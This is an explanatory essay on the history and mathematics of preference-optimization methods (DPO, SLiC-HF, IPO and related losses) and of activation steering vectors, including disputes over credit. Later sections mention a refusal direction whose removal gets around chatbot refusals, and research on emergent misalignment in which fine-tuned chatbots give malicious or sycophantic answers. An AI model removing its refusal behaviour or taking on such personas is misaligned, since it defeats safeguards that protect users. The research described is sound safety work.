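### SLiC-HF

SLiC-HF reached the public less than two weeks before DPO. Zhao and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and Google Research, did not begin from the RLHF objective. Their group already had a method called Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC), which trained a model to give higher probability to texts that were closer to a reference text. For SLiC-HF they replaced closeness with human preference. The loss is

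$$L_{\text{SLiC-HF}} = \max\left(0,\; \delta - \log \pi_\theta(y_w) + \log \pi_\theta(y_l)\right) - \lambda\log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{ref}})$$

The ranking term is zero once the preferred answer's log-probability exceeds the other's by the margin $\delta$, which was 1 in the experiments. Until then, training pushes the two log-probabilities apart. The remaining term is ordinary supervised training on a good example text $y_{\text{ref}}$, which keeps the model close to where it started. The formula doesn't use the frozen model, and this saves memory.

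Zhao and colleagues ran the method in two ways. In one, the fine-tuned model wrote eight summaries of each post, and a separate model trained on human choices sorted them into better and worse pairs. In the other, called SLiC-HF-direct, they trained directly on the human-labelled pairs, with no reward or ranking model. SLiC-HF-direct takes the same approach as DPO with a different loss, and it was public first. DPO therefore did not introduce the general idea of training on preference pairs without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

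Training directly on the human-labelled pairs didn't work as well as Zhao and colleagues wanted. The summaries kept getting longer throughout training, and they suspected this was because other models had written the texts in those pairs. When they stopped training at the best point, an automatic judge preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 83% of the time. The model's summaries averaged 41 words, against 27 for the human ones. The starting model scored 45%, and the version with a ranking model scored 86%. The judge was the same ranking model that had labelled the training pairs for the 86% version, so that score is probably inflated.

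The human ratings are better evidence. Raters compared four summaries for each of 100 posts and chose SLiC-HF's 73% of the time, the human-written one 13%, and those from two simpler training methods 5% each. SLiC-HF also won 66% of comparisons against a PPO model from OpenAI with about eight times as many parameters. Its summaries were slightly longer, however, and the two models were roughly even when Zhao and colleagues controlled for length.

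The two May papers used the same Reddit summarization task and the same human preference data, which OpenAI researchers had collected and released in 2020. Neither group needed to hire people to compare thousands of summaries. But the groups trained different models and used different judges, so DPO's 61% and SLiC-HF's 86% don't show which method is better.

Neither paper mentions the other method. Zhao and colleagues published first, so they could hardly have cited the DPO paper, and Rafailov and colleagues cite neither SLiC paper among their 51 references. The papers came out less than two weeks apart, far too little time for the Stanford group to have read the Google paper and then run all its own experiments. The formulas also suggest independent work. DPO's loss is derived from the RLHF objective and needs the frozen model, while SLiC-HF's comes from an older ranking method and doesn't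 need it. Unless the groups had private contact that neither recorded, they developed their methods independently.

### IPO

The October paper was a different kind of work. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, set out to explain the practical methods and found a weakness in DPO. All seven were at Google DeepMind, and their preprint had been public since October 2023. They wrote a general objective:

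$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\Psi\left(P(y \succ y')\right)\right] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0\right)$$

Here $y$ is sampled from the model being trained and $y'$ from whatever produced the data. $\tau$ serves the same purpose as $\beta$, and $\Psi$ can be any non-decreasing function. If $\Psi(q) = \log(q/(1-q))$ and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the optimal policy is the same as for RLHF and DPO.

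With that choice, $\Psi$ has no upper limit. Raising the chance of winning from 50% to 60% adds about 0.4 to $\Psi$, but raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds about 2.3. If one answer always wins, the reward difference has to be infinite, and DPO drives the losing answer's probability to zero however large the KL penalty is. Small samples often make it look as if one answer always wins. If 80% of people prefer an answer, three raters will still agree unanimously on it about half the time, and the data will show a preference of 100%. Azar and colleagues suggest that ordinary RLHF avoids the worst of this because its reward models never fit the data perfectly, a protection DPO loses by removing the reward model.

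Their remedy was to set $\Psi(q) = q$. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) has the loss

$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\rho - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

with the same $\rho$ as DPO. The original paper prints an extra factor of $\tau$ in front of the square, while *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) gives the form above. IPO pulls the log-ratio gap towards a fixed target, so it also pushes back when the gap gets too large. The target can be too small as well. If the frozen model favours the wrong answer by more than $1/(2\tau)$, a model with zero IPO loss still ranks the pair wrongly.

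Azar and colleagues' experiments used no language model. In the simplest case there are two possible answers, the frozen model gives each a probability of one half, and one always wins. DPO ends at 100% for the winner whatever $\tau$ is. IPO ends at $\sigma(0.5/\tau)$, which is about 62% for $\tau = 1$ and 99% for $\tau = 0.1$. Azar and colleagues trained both methods on cases with three answers and found the same contrast over ten repetitions. In a case with four answers, DPO chose one that beat a single rival 99% of the time but lost to the two others, while IPO chose the one that beat all its rivals. These results show that the flaw exists and that IPO fixes it in small cases, but not how much the flaw matters for a real chatbot, which they left to later work.

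Azar and colleagues make clear that IPO came from DPO. They adopt DPO's notation, follow its derivation to a certain point, and mark where they depart from it. They describe DPO and SLiC-HF together as having shown that training can skip the reward model, though only the direct version of SLiC-HF does so. They then analyse DPO in detail and do not return to SLiC-HF, which came from their own company.

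### One pair, three losses

Suppose the model under training gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −12.0 and the other answer −12.5, while the frozen model gives them −12.5 and −12.2. Training has raised the preferred answer's log-probability by 0.5 and lowered the other's by 0.3, so the log-ratio gap is 0.8. Let $\beta$ and $\tau$ both be 0.1 and the SLiC-HF margin be 1.

| Method | Calculation | Loss | When this pair stops pushing the answers apart |
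|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(0.1 × 0.8) | 0.654 | Never, though the push weakens |
| IPO | (0.8 − 5)² | 17.64 | At a log-ratio gap of 5 |
| SLiC-HF, ranking term | max(0, 1 − 0.5) | 0.5 | At a log-ratio gap of 1.3 |

The sizes of the losses can't be meaningfully compared, because each method has its own scale. The last column is more informative. SLiC-HF depends only on the model being trained, where the preferred answer leads by 0.5 and needs to lead by 1. In the frozen model, the rejected answer leads by 0.3, so a lead of 1 in the trained model corresponds to a log-ratio gap of 1.3.

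The difference is greater for a pair that the frozen model already ranks correctly by a wide margin. If the preferred answer starts with a lead of 2, SLiC-HF's ranking term is zero and the model learns nothing from the pair. DPO and IPO both start from a gap of zero, so they still push the answers further apart.

All three ranking terms can also improve while the preferred answer becomes less likely. If training lowers the two log-probabilities in the example to −13.0 and −14.0, all three losses improve, and SLiC-HF's ranking term falls to zero. With DPO, both answers often become less likely in practice. SLiC-HF's supervised term works against this by rewarding the model for keeping good text probable.

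### What a shared family shows

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, put all three methods into one formula. They noticed that predicting which of two answers a person will prefer is a yes-or-no classification problem, and statisticians had been designing losses for those for decades. Each loss is a function $f$ that is small when the prediction is right:

$$L = f(\beta\rho)$$

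The logistic loss, $f(z) = \log(1+e^{-z})$, gives DPO. The squared loss, $(z-1)^2$, gives IPO, up to a constant factor and with $\beta = 2\tau$. For the pair above, the squared loss is $(0.16 - 1)^2 \approx 0.706$, and multiplying by the constant factor, 25, gives back 17.64. The hinge loss, $\max(0, 1-z)$, familiar from the support vector machines of the 1990s, gives a version of SLiC. Tang and colleagues proved that, for any such $f$, the exact minimum of the loss is the same model you would get by first fitting a reward model with $f$ and then solving the KL-penalized problem.

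SLiC-HF fits this family only after two changes. Tang and colleagues say they leave out its supervised term, which keeps the model near its starting point. They also measure both answers against the frozen model, a comparison that DPO had introduced to this kind of loss and that the ranking term in the May 2023 paper doesn't make. For the same pair, their version gives a loss of 0.92 where the published one gives 0.5.

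Even if the fit had been perfect, it wouldn't show that the groups had the same insight, because a formula can belong to the family before anyone thinks of using it for preference training. The hinge loss was in print by 1995, and nobody thinks its inventors had discovered preference training for language models. Tang and colleagues also list three classification losses that belong to the family as much as DPO does, though nobody had yet turned them into a preference method.

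"Generalized Preference Optimization" shows that IPO can be derived from the squared loss, in a different way from the original derivation. Six of the seven IPO researchers also worked on this paper, so mostly the same people derived the same loss in two ways. A reader who had only the final formula couldn't tell which derivation came first.

The equivalence also holds only at the exact optimum, and real training stops well short of it. Tang and colleagues show that the offline losses constrain the model only on the answers in the dataset, which generally differs from the KL penalty in the original objective.

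Two groups working on the same problem will often write down the same expression because the problem leaves few sensible alternatives, so a match does not show copying. Better evidence of influence comes from details that could easily have been different, such as symbols, default settings or mistakes. IPO shares DPO's symbols for the preferred and rejected answers, and Azar and colleagues say where they got them. SLiC-HF uses plus and minus signs instead. The DPO paper has neither SLiC-HF's margin of 1 nor its supervised term, either of which would have been a reason for suspicion.

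### Four methods in the spring of 2024

The equation behind DPO soon produced a larger cluster. For the best possible model, the scaled log-ratio gap $\beta\rho$ equals the difference between the two answers' rewards. DPO uses only the information about which answer won. Someone who also has numerical scores can train the model to satisfy the equation itself:

$$L = \left(\beta\rho - \left[r(y_1) - r(y_2)\right]\right)^2$$

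Here $\rho$ compares any two answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$. If the reward model in the worked example scores the preferred answer 1.5 points higher, the loss is $(0.08 - 1.5)^2$, or about 2.02, and training on the pair stops widening the gap once it reaches 15. If the score is only 0.1 points higher, training stops widening the gap at 1. A narrow win therefore has a small effect, whereas DPO treats every win alike.

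Four groups published methods built on this equation between late April and late June 2024. Zhaolin Gao and colleagues, mostly at universities, were first with *REBEL*. They wanted a simpler replacement for PPO, so the model writes new answers, fits the equation to them, and then serves as the frozen model for the next round. Adam Fisch and colleagues at Google followed in May with *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. They were trying to correct DPO's overconfidence on a fixed dataset, the problem IPO had addressed, and used several reward models to allow for errors in any one of them.

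Nvidia's version, reward-aware preference optimization, appeared in June in the technical report on its Nemotron-4 340B model. Nvidia objected that DPO ignores how much better the winning answer is. Its own loss turns both differences into probabilities and measures how far apart those are, so it isn't strictly a squared error. At the end of June, Yannis Flet-Berliac and colleagues at Cohere published *Contrastive Policy Gradient*, which they derived from reinforcement learning.

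The Cohere method looks the least like the others until one works out the gradient. Write $s(y) = r(y) - \beta\log(\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_0(y))$ for an answer's reward minus its penalty. The squared loss above is then $(s(y_1) - s(y_2))^2$, and reducing it moves the model in the direction

$$\left(s(y_1) - s(y_2)\right)\left(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_1) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_2)\right)$$

This is a standard reinforcement learning update in which each answer is the baseline for the other. One researcher can arrive at it by fitting a regression and another by improving a policy gradient, and their programs will do the same thing.

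The equation had been public since October 2023, which weakens the case for calling this a fourfold discovery. Azar and colleagues wrote it for a general score while deriving IPO, then squared the error for one particular score, an answer's average chance of beating a rival. Replacing that score with a reward model's output gives the 2024 loss. All four groups knew and cited DPO. Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar, the first author of the IPO paper, also co-wrote the Cohere paper.

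The four groups started from the same point and probably took the last step independently, since their papers came out within about two months and each group had its own reason for wanting the method. Citations among the four would add little evidence, because researchers often add references to rival work when they revise a preprint, so a citation in the current version doesn't show what they had read while doing the experiments. The university group has the earliest date, by about a month. Nvidia and Cohere don't fit neatly as either frontier labs or outsiders, since both train large models but aren't usually counted among the leaders.

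### Why DPO got the name

By most measures, DPO was easily the most influential of these methods. In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his online book on RLHF, Lambert credits it with starting an academic movement, and says that SLiC-HF was technically the first modern method of this kind but didn't catch on. In an earlier version, he attributed this to "a combination of luck and effectiveness". He later changed that to "a combination of factors" and added that the adoption of research methods is always hard to untangle. Lambert is well placed to judge, but he isn't detached, since he led the report on Tülu 3, which was trained with DPO.

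It is plausible that DPO works better than SLiC-HF, but this has been poorly tested. Neither May paper compares the two. Tang and colleagues found that the losses in their family performed about equally well once they had tuned $\beta$ for each, but they tested an altered version of SLiC. The best evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues, who reported that the simple version of their own method had trouble with length and that the better version needed an 11-billion-parameter ranking model.

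That also qualifies the argument from simplicity. Taken alone, SLiC-HF-direct is at least as simple as DPO and needs less memory, because it has no frozen model. But DPO offered a simple recipe that its inventors could recommend without reservation. The core of its loss takes about four lines of code, which Lambert reprints from the Stanford group's original public implementation. Azar and colleagues, by contrast, state that they did not provide source code for IPO.

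The choice of models may have mattered as much. The Stanford group used GPT-J and Pythia, open models of the same general type as the chatbots hobbyists and small companies wanted to build. Zhao and colleagues used T5, which was also open but has a different design, with separate parts for processing input and generating output. DPO still took time to catch on. According to Lambert, people first had to discover that it needs surprisingly low learning rates. The breakthrough came in October 2023 with Zephyr-β, an open chatbot. Tülu 2, Llama 3 Instruct and Nemotron-4 340B later used DPO or a variant of it. Luck could easily have played a part in the five months before Zephyr-β, since a few people had to keep adjusting a method that wasn't yet working well for them.

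Presentation probably helped too. Zhao and colleagues describe their main contribution as showing how to apply SLiC, an existing method, to human preferences. Rafailov and colleagues claimed to solve the standard RLHF problem itself with a simple loss, and subtitled their paper *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*. Their derivation was short enough to write on a blackboard. The name Direct Preference Optimization could also describe almost any method of this kind, and IPO and Generalized Preference Optimization both kept "Preference Optimization" in their names.

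By October 2023, even Azar and colleagues at Google DeepMind were treating DPO as the method to analyse. Any citation advantage a famous institution usually has didn't decide this case. But this is only one case, and simplicity, code, open models and a good title all favoured the DPO paper, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

### Preference optimization in 2025 and 2026

In a version of his chapter that cites work from December 2025, Lambert still recommends that most practitioners start with these methods. Most of the preference data is now synthetic, meaning a strong AI model does the judging. He also reports that reinforcement learning performed slightly better than DPO in several controlled comparisons, and he expects the recent investment in reasoning models, which rely mainly on reinforcement learning, to make that advantage permanent.

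Lambert describes another near-tie, between the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, two open models released in 2025. Both teams built their preference data by taking the preferred answers from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion. He says they came up with this pairing "concurrently and independently". Both were drawing on the idea that the contrast between the two answers matters more than where they came from, and Qwen offered a large and a very small model in one family. Their identical choice is therefore weaker evidence of copying than such an arbitrary detail would normally be.

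Researchers are still working on the theory. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) has DPO in its title and cites IPO and SLiC-HF among its references, which roughly reflects the relative prominence of the three methods today. Some researchers are also restoring the separate preference model that DPO removed. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang (2026) asked why versions of DPO that repeatedly collect new answers do better than the original. His experiments suggested that a key reason is the separate preference model those versions use. He proposes training such a model, then distilling its judgments into the language model. Zhao and colleagues had also got their best results in 2023 by training a separate model to rank the answers.

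## Steering vectors: what the participants claimed

The preference-optimization groups said little in public about who deserved credit, but the people who developed steering vectors argued about it in forum comments that are still public. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations while it runs, to change its behaviour. Most of the early work came from outside the frontier labs, but Anthropic produced the best-known demonstration in May 2024, when it briefly released Golden Gate Claude, a version of its chatbot that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. Alex Turner, who had led one of the outside teams, then returned to the forums to "claim the points I earned here".

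### How steering works

The simplest way to make a steering vector starts with two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "Love" and "Hate". The researcher runs the model on each prompt and records the activations at a chosen layer. If $h(p)$ stands for the activations that prompt $p$ produces there, the steering vector is

$$v = h(p_+) - h(p_-)$$

The subtraction removes much of what the two prompts have in common. While the model processes a new text, the researcher intervenes at the same layer and replaces the activations $x$ with

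$$x' = x + c\,v$$

The coefficient $c$ sets the strength, and a negative value reverses the direction. If "Love" gives (3, 1) and "Hate" gives (1, 2), their difference is the vector (2, −1). With a coefficient of 5, an activation of (4, 4) becomes (14, −1), which the later layers then process with the model's weights unchanged.

In a forum post, Turner and four colleagues demonstrated this on GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI language model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. They took the "Love" and "Hate" activations just before layer 6 and used a coefficient of 5. Given the prompt "I hate you because", the unmodified model continued, "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen." When the team changed the activations at only two words of the prompt, "I" and "hate", the model continued, "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

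The team said this example was the best of 30 attempts and most of the others were the best of three. It also reported failures. Adding "Love" without subtracting "Hate" didn't make the text loving, even at a coefficient of 10. The team searched for about an hour without finding a vector that would make the model speak French, though a reader soon built one that produced very bad French. In a less selective test, a "wedding" vector made the model better at predicting sentences about weddings and no worse at predicting unrelated ones.

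### Smile vectors and the first steering vectors

The arithmetic is much older than this experiment. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues showed that adding and subtracting word embeddings could capture relationships such as that between a country and its capital. By 2015 researchers were doing the same with models that generate images. Tom White's "smile vector" of 2016 was the average representation of smiling faces minus the average for faces that weren't smiling, and adding it to another face's representation made that face smile. Women smiled more often than men in White's photographs, so the vector also made faces look less masculine until he balanced the numbers of men and women.

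The closest precedent in language models is a 2022 paper by Nishant Subramani, Nivedita Suresh and Matthew Peters, *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*. They used a small version of GPT-2, with 117 million parameters. They chose a sentence, froze the model, and used an optimization algorithm to search for a vector $z$ that would make the model write that sentence:

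$$z^* = \arg\max_z \; \log P(\text{sentence} \mid z \text{ added to the activations})$$

The model then reproduced the chosen sentences almost perfectly, scoring above 99 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap. Subramani and colleagues also changed the sentiment of sentences by adding and subtracting these vectors. So by 2022 they had published the name "steering vectors", the method of adding them to a language model's activations, and some of the vector arithmetic.

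Turner's team acknowledged in its post that others had already steered language models by adding vectors, but claimed to be the first to do so without using optimization to find the vectors. The team's later preprint, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), cites Subramani and colleagues for the term "steering vector".

Finding the vector without optimization makes experiments much faster, since two short runs of the model replace a search. Turner's team also argued that researchers learn more from a success this way. An optimizer might find a strange vector that happens to produce the desired words, but if simple subtraction works, the model probably already represents the difference between love and hate along a direction.

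Even this narrower claim had competition from Jack Merullo and colleagues, whose work the post describes as parallel. They took the vector that one layer of a model added in turning "Poland" into "Warsaw" and used it in another context to turn "China" into "Beijing". They were studying how models recall facts, though, while Turner's team wanted a general way to control behaviour.

### Five versions in two years

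Before working on language models, Turner's team studied a small network that had learned to find cheese in a maze. They subtracted its activations on a maze without the cheese from its activations on the same maze with the cheese. Subtracting this "cheese vector" while the network ran made it behave almost as if the cheese weren't there. LessWrong's *Activation Engineering*, a list of forum posts on the subject, dates the maze results to 11 March 2023 and the GPT-2-XL post to 13 May.

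Kenneth Li and colleagues at Harvard published Inference-Time Intervention in June. They looked for attention heads (parts of the model that move information between words) whose activations distinguished true answers from false ones, and shifted those activations in the truthful direction. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the method raised the Alpaca model's truthfulness from 32.5% to 65.1%. Most of the question categories improved, according to a Bau Lab course page. The preprint came out less than a month after the GPT-2-XL post, so the team had probably done most of its experiments before the post appeared.

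In October, Andy Zou and colleagues from the Center for AI Safety (a nonprofit) and several universities published *Representation Engineering*. They collected activations from many contrasting prompts, extracted directions for concepts such as honesty, and used them to monitor and control models. This was a broader programme than Turner's. Dan Hendrycks, a co-author who directs the Center for AI Safety and posts on the forum as Dan H, points out that the paper covers editing a model's weights as well as its activations.

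The fifth version, Contrastive Activation Addition, followed in December. Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used many pairs of examples instead of one, such as factual and hallucinated answers, and averaged the differences:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[h(p_{i+}) - h(p_{i-})\right]$$

They added the averaged vector at every position after the user's prompt. Averaging helps because the two examples in any single pair also differ in accidental ways, such as length or topic, and these differences tend to cancel over many pairs.

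| First public | Researchers | Where they worked | How they found the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Subramani and colleagues | Mainly the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit | Searched for one that produced a chosen sentence |
| May 2023 | Turner's team | Outside the labs, on a grant | Subtracted activations for two prompts |
| June 2023 | Li and colleagues | Harvard | Compared true and false answers in selected attention heads |
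| October 2023 | Zou and colleagues | Center for AI Safety and universities | Found the main direction among many differences |
| December 2023 | Rimsky and colleagues | Anthropic and elsewhere | Averaged the differences over many pairs |

Only the last group included people from a frontier lab. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and Turner were both co-authors. Nina Rimsky now publishes as Nina Panickssery, and LessWrong lists July 2023 posts under that name about steering a model away from sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Much of the December paper's approach was therefore public five months earlier.

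The idea of averaging was public even earlier. White had used it in 2016, and in a footnote to the GPT-2-XL post, the team mentioned averaging steering vectors as something they hadn't tried. A reader commented that they would have guessed a method that takes several pairs of prompts, averages the differences, and adds the result at every position in the new text. This is very close to Contrastive Activation Addition, but the reader didn't test it. Rimsky and colleagues have a good claim to having shown that the method works on a modern chatbot, but a much weaker claim to having thought of it.

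### The argument under the GPT-2-XL post

The post was popular on LessWrong, where it received more than 400 points. One reader, Thomas Kwa, called it the most impressive concrete achievement in alignment he had seen, though by 25 May he ranked reinforcement learning from human feedback higher.

Dan H asked for a more thorough discussion of related work. He had been looking for *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, a December 2022 paper whose authors included Ludwig Schmidt, and eventually found one sentence about it in a footnote. Task arithmetic uses the same algebra on a model's weights $\theta$, the numbers fixed by training:

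$$\tau = \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} - \theta_{\text{original}}, \qquad \theta' = \theta + \lambda\tau$$

Subtracting a model's original weights from its weights after fine-tuning on a task gives a "task vector", which researchers can add to the model's weights to strengthen an ability or subtract to weaken it.

Part of the argument came from a misunderstanding. Dan H thought the related-work section discussed only two papers, because a formatting break made it look as if it ended early. A moderator counted about ten, and Turner said there were 14, some of them in footnotes. Dan H accepted the correction but stood by his main point, that the post needed to compare its method properly with the most similar earlier work.

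Turner answered that his team's method, unlike task arithmetic, changes activations rather than weights and needs no fine-tuning. Another participant added that a steering vector needs far less data and computing power than a task vector. Dan H asked whether the more efficient method performed worse, and the other participant agreed that someone should test the two against each other, which nobody in the exchange had done.

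jsteinhardt, the account of Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, gave the most developed criticism. He wrote that the post "adapted some well-explored ideas" to a use that interested its authors. In his view, modifying weights and modifying activations are variations on one idea, and so are working with images and working with language. He also considered averaging and optimization similar, because taking a simple average is more or less the same as taking one step of gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks.

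This last point is exactly right for one common case. Suppose someone trains a linear classifier to tell loving texts from hateful ones by their activations. It scores each activation $x$ as $w \cdot x$, with the label $y = 1$ for love and $-1$ for hate. With the logistic loss and equal numbers of each,

$$L(w) = \text{mean}\,\log\left(1 + e^{-y\,w\cdot x}\right), \qquad \nabla L(0) = -\tfrac{1}{4}\left(\mu_+ - \mu_-\right)$$

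where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average activations for loving and hateful texts. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so one step from $w = 0$ gives a multiple of $\mu_+ - \mu_-$, which is the steering vector. With one text of each kind, it is Turner's subtraction.

However, the comparison doesn't extend to the closest precedent, the work of Subramani and colleagues. They adjusted their vector according to its effect on the model's output instead of training a classifier, and a single step of that procedure won't generally give the difference between two prompts' activations. Steinhardt was right that the parts were familiar, but it was still uncertain whether this combination would work in a language model. Outsiders thought so too, since people were betting on it in prediction markets before the post came out.

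Both sides could quote the post in their favour. Its summary carefully claims only to be the first without optimization, while its conclusion calls activation additions "a brand new way to interact with language models". Steinhardt worried that readers would remember the conclusion, and took Kwa's enthusiasm as a sign that this had already happened. The summary's claim holds up reasonably well, but the conclusion overstates it.

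The most useful statements in the exchange are those that didn't help the people making them, because they are easier to believe than the claims each side made for itself. Turner's team had volunteered that it wasn't the first to steer a language model. Steinhardt called the post significantly more thorough than nearly everything else on LessWrong and said he had aimed his complaint partly at the moderators. Turner thanked him and said the criticism would probably improve the forthcoming paper.

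Dan H also proposed deciding who was first by the date a full-length paper appears on arXiv. Otherwise, he argued, people would rush out fragments to claim ideas before doing careful work. Under this rule, Li and colleagues come before Turner's team, whose preprint dates from August. If forum posts count, Turner's team comes first by a few weeks.

His group published *Representation Engineering* five months after this exchange. That work may or may not have been under way in May, but he clearly had a stake in who got credit for steering. His stake doesn't make him wrong about the missing comparison, which anyone could check in the post.

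### A later argument, with the roles changed

In April 2024 another group of outside researchers posted evidence that a single direction in a chatbot's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests. Dan H, this time defending his own work, passed on a message from Zou that a section of *Representation Engineering* "shows exactly this". They also argued that knowingly leaving out such similar experiments would normally count as citation misconduct, though they acknowledged that the norms for blog posts are weaker.

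A member of the refusal team apologized for forgetting to include a related-work section, added one, and removed the instructions for citing the post. The team said it had drawn inspiration from *Representation Engineering* but denied that its own work was the same. Neel Nanda, who had supervised the project, agreed to cite the paper, and Dan H then wrote that this would settle the matter if the coverage was fair.

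The technical disagreement was about how to remove a direction. The refusal team used projection. If $d$ is the refusal direction, with length one, projection takes out however much of it each activation contains:

$$x' = x - (x \cdot d)\,d$$

Zou replied that his group had already added and subtracted directions, and that projection is the same operation with a particular coefficient. This is true for any single activation, but the coefficient needed depends on the activation. If $d$ is (1, 0), projection turns both (3, 4) and (1, 4) into (0, 4). Subtracting $3d$ also turns (3, 4) into (0, 4), but it turns (1, 4) into (−2, 4). The two methods are therefore closely related but not the same.

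Dan H added that his group had tried using projection to get around refusals and found no substantial benefit over simple addition. He may well be right, but outsiders would have to take his word for this negative result.

### Turner's prediction

Turner made several claims in his statement after Golden Gate Claude, and most of them can be checked against his team's earlier posts. He wrote that in January 2023, right after the cheese vector worked, he gave the technique a 60% chance of being a big deal for large language models (LLMs), "well before anyone ran LLM steering vectors". He also called his team's maze and GPT-2 papers "under-cited/-credited" and asked people to cite them.

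The maze post of March 2023 does contain the 60% prediction, but it is narrower than Turner's later description of it. He predicted that his technique could quickly remove or modify a language model's values without any training, and added that whether it would work well, deeply or reliably was "another question entirely". He had lowered the figure to 35% on 4 March, after some other vectors failed in the maze, and raised it to 65% on 9 March.

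The January date comes from Turner himself, so it is less convincing than a date from someone else would be. The post shows that he had made the prediction by 11 March, two months before the GPT-2-XL results, and there is no particular reason to doubt that he first wrote it down in January.

The phrase "well before anyone ran LLM steering vectors" is wrong, because Subramani and colleagues ran them in 2022 and used that name. Turner knew this, since his team's post discusses their paper as the most closely related work. In a comment under that post, he said he had found two papers that steered language models by adding activation vectors, one from 2022 and one from 2023. The note of 9 March also gives "learning about related work in this vein" as one reason for raising his estimate. LessWrong also lists a post from 14 December 2022 about directions in language models' activations that affect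 their output.

His sentence would be more defensible if he meant steering vectors made without optimization, or if he didn't count a model with 117 million parameters as large. More likely, he was writing quickly about something he was proud of and left out a qualification he had made carefully a year earlier. His 2023 account is better evidence than his 2024 one because he wrote it closer to the events, with four co-authors, and for readers he expected to check it.

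Turner still deserves some credit for the prediction, because it was specific. He proposed running a model on prompts that lead to nice and not-nice completions, computing a "niceness vector", and adding it to later runs. Several groups, including some at frontier labs, went on to do much the same thing.

Steering has become a large research topic, but whether it became a big deal is harder to judge. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of controlling language models and found that ordinary prompting did better than steering methods. Turner, who had by then joined Google DeepMind and had no obvious reason to exaggerate such a result, reported something similar in January 2025. His group's steering vectors had improved earlier versions of Gemini, but they didn't beat prompting on a newer version, and the group ended the project.

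### What Anthropic took from the earlier work

Golden Gate Claude didn't use a pair of contrasting prompts. Its direction was that of the sparse-autoencoder feature for the bridge from *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Anthropic held this feature at a fixed high value, which changes the activations like this:

$$x' = x + \left(c - f(x)\right)d$$

Here $f(x)$ is how active the feature already is, $d$ is its direction and $c$ is the chosen value. If $c$ is 10 and the feature is off, this adds $10d$, but if the feature is already at 4, it adds only $6d$. So Golden Gate Claude and GPT-2-XL were both steered by adding a direction, but for Golden Gate Claude the amount depended on the text and the direction came from a different procedure.

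Anthropic could have arrived at this without Turner's team. It had already held its Arabic feature on in October 2023, and once researchers have a feature, turning it up is an obvious experiment. On the other hand, people at Anthropic knew about the GPT-2-XL work from the start. The post thanks Chris Olah, who led Anthropic's interpretability research, for feedback, and it credits Tristan Hume, another Anthropic researcher, with suggesting a test. Monte MacDiarmid, who ran the quantitative experiments for Turner's team, was by 2024 a co-author of *Scaling Monosemanticity*. (The Turner on that paper is Nicholas Turner, not Alex.)

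These connections gave Anthropic's researchers ample opportunity to learn from Turner's team, but they don't show what the researchers learned. MacDiarmid worked on both projects and is probably the person best placed to know, though even he could describe only his own part in a paper with more than twenty authors.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* has a paragraph on activation steering in its discussion of related work. The paragraph traces the idea back to vector arithmetic in image-generating models and mentions Representation Engineering, so Anthropic didn't present steering as its own invention. Turner's complaint was about the wider field, and one company's references can't confirm or refute it.

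### Directions for personality and misalignment

In 2025, frontier labs and outside researchers again reached similar results at about the same time. In February, a group including Jan Betley and Owain Evans reported that fine-tuning a chatbot to write insecure code could make it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Researchers in several places then looked for the cause in the model's activations.

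Jacob Dunefsky's post *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too* is dated 14 April on LessWrong. If one vector can produce the behaviour, fine-tuning may produce it by pushing the model in a similar direction. Two groups published evidence on this within days of each other in mid-June.

*Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, by Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues, extracted a misalignment direction from one misaligned model. Removing that direction from other models, fine-tuned on different data, also made them behave much better. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, led by Miles Wang, used sparse autoencoders to compare a model before and after harmful training. It identified a "toxic persona" feature that strongly affected the misalignment. Turning the feature up made the misbehaviour worse, and turning it down reduced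 it.

The June papers came out too close together for either group to have planned its experiments around the other's results. The groups reached the same finding by different methods, which makes it a good candidate for a multiple discovery. Both started from the February paper, which had given many researchers the same puzzle, and used tools that were standard by then.

Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* followed at the end of July. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues started with a written description of a trait, such as evil, sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate. Their system generated instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait, then averaged the difference in activations to get a vector for it, much as Rimsky and colleagues had done. Chen and colleagues also added the vector during training, so that training would change the model's weights less in that direction. They found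 that this helped stop the trait from developing.

*Persona Vectors* cites Turner's team and both June papers. The citations don't show that the June papers shaped the project, because six weeks is enough time to add references but probably not enough to design and run all the experiments. The influence of earlier work by Turner's team and by Rimsky and colleagues is clearer, since the method is largely theirs, with prompt writing automated.

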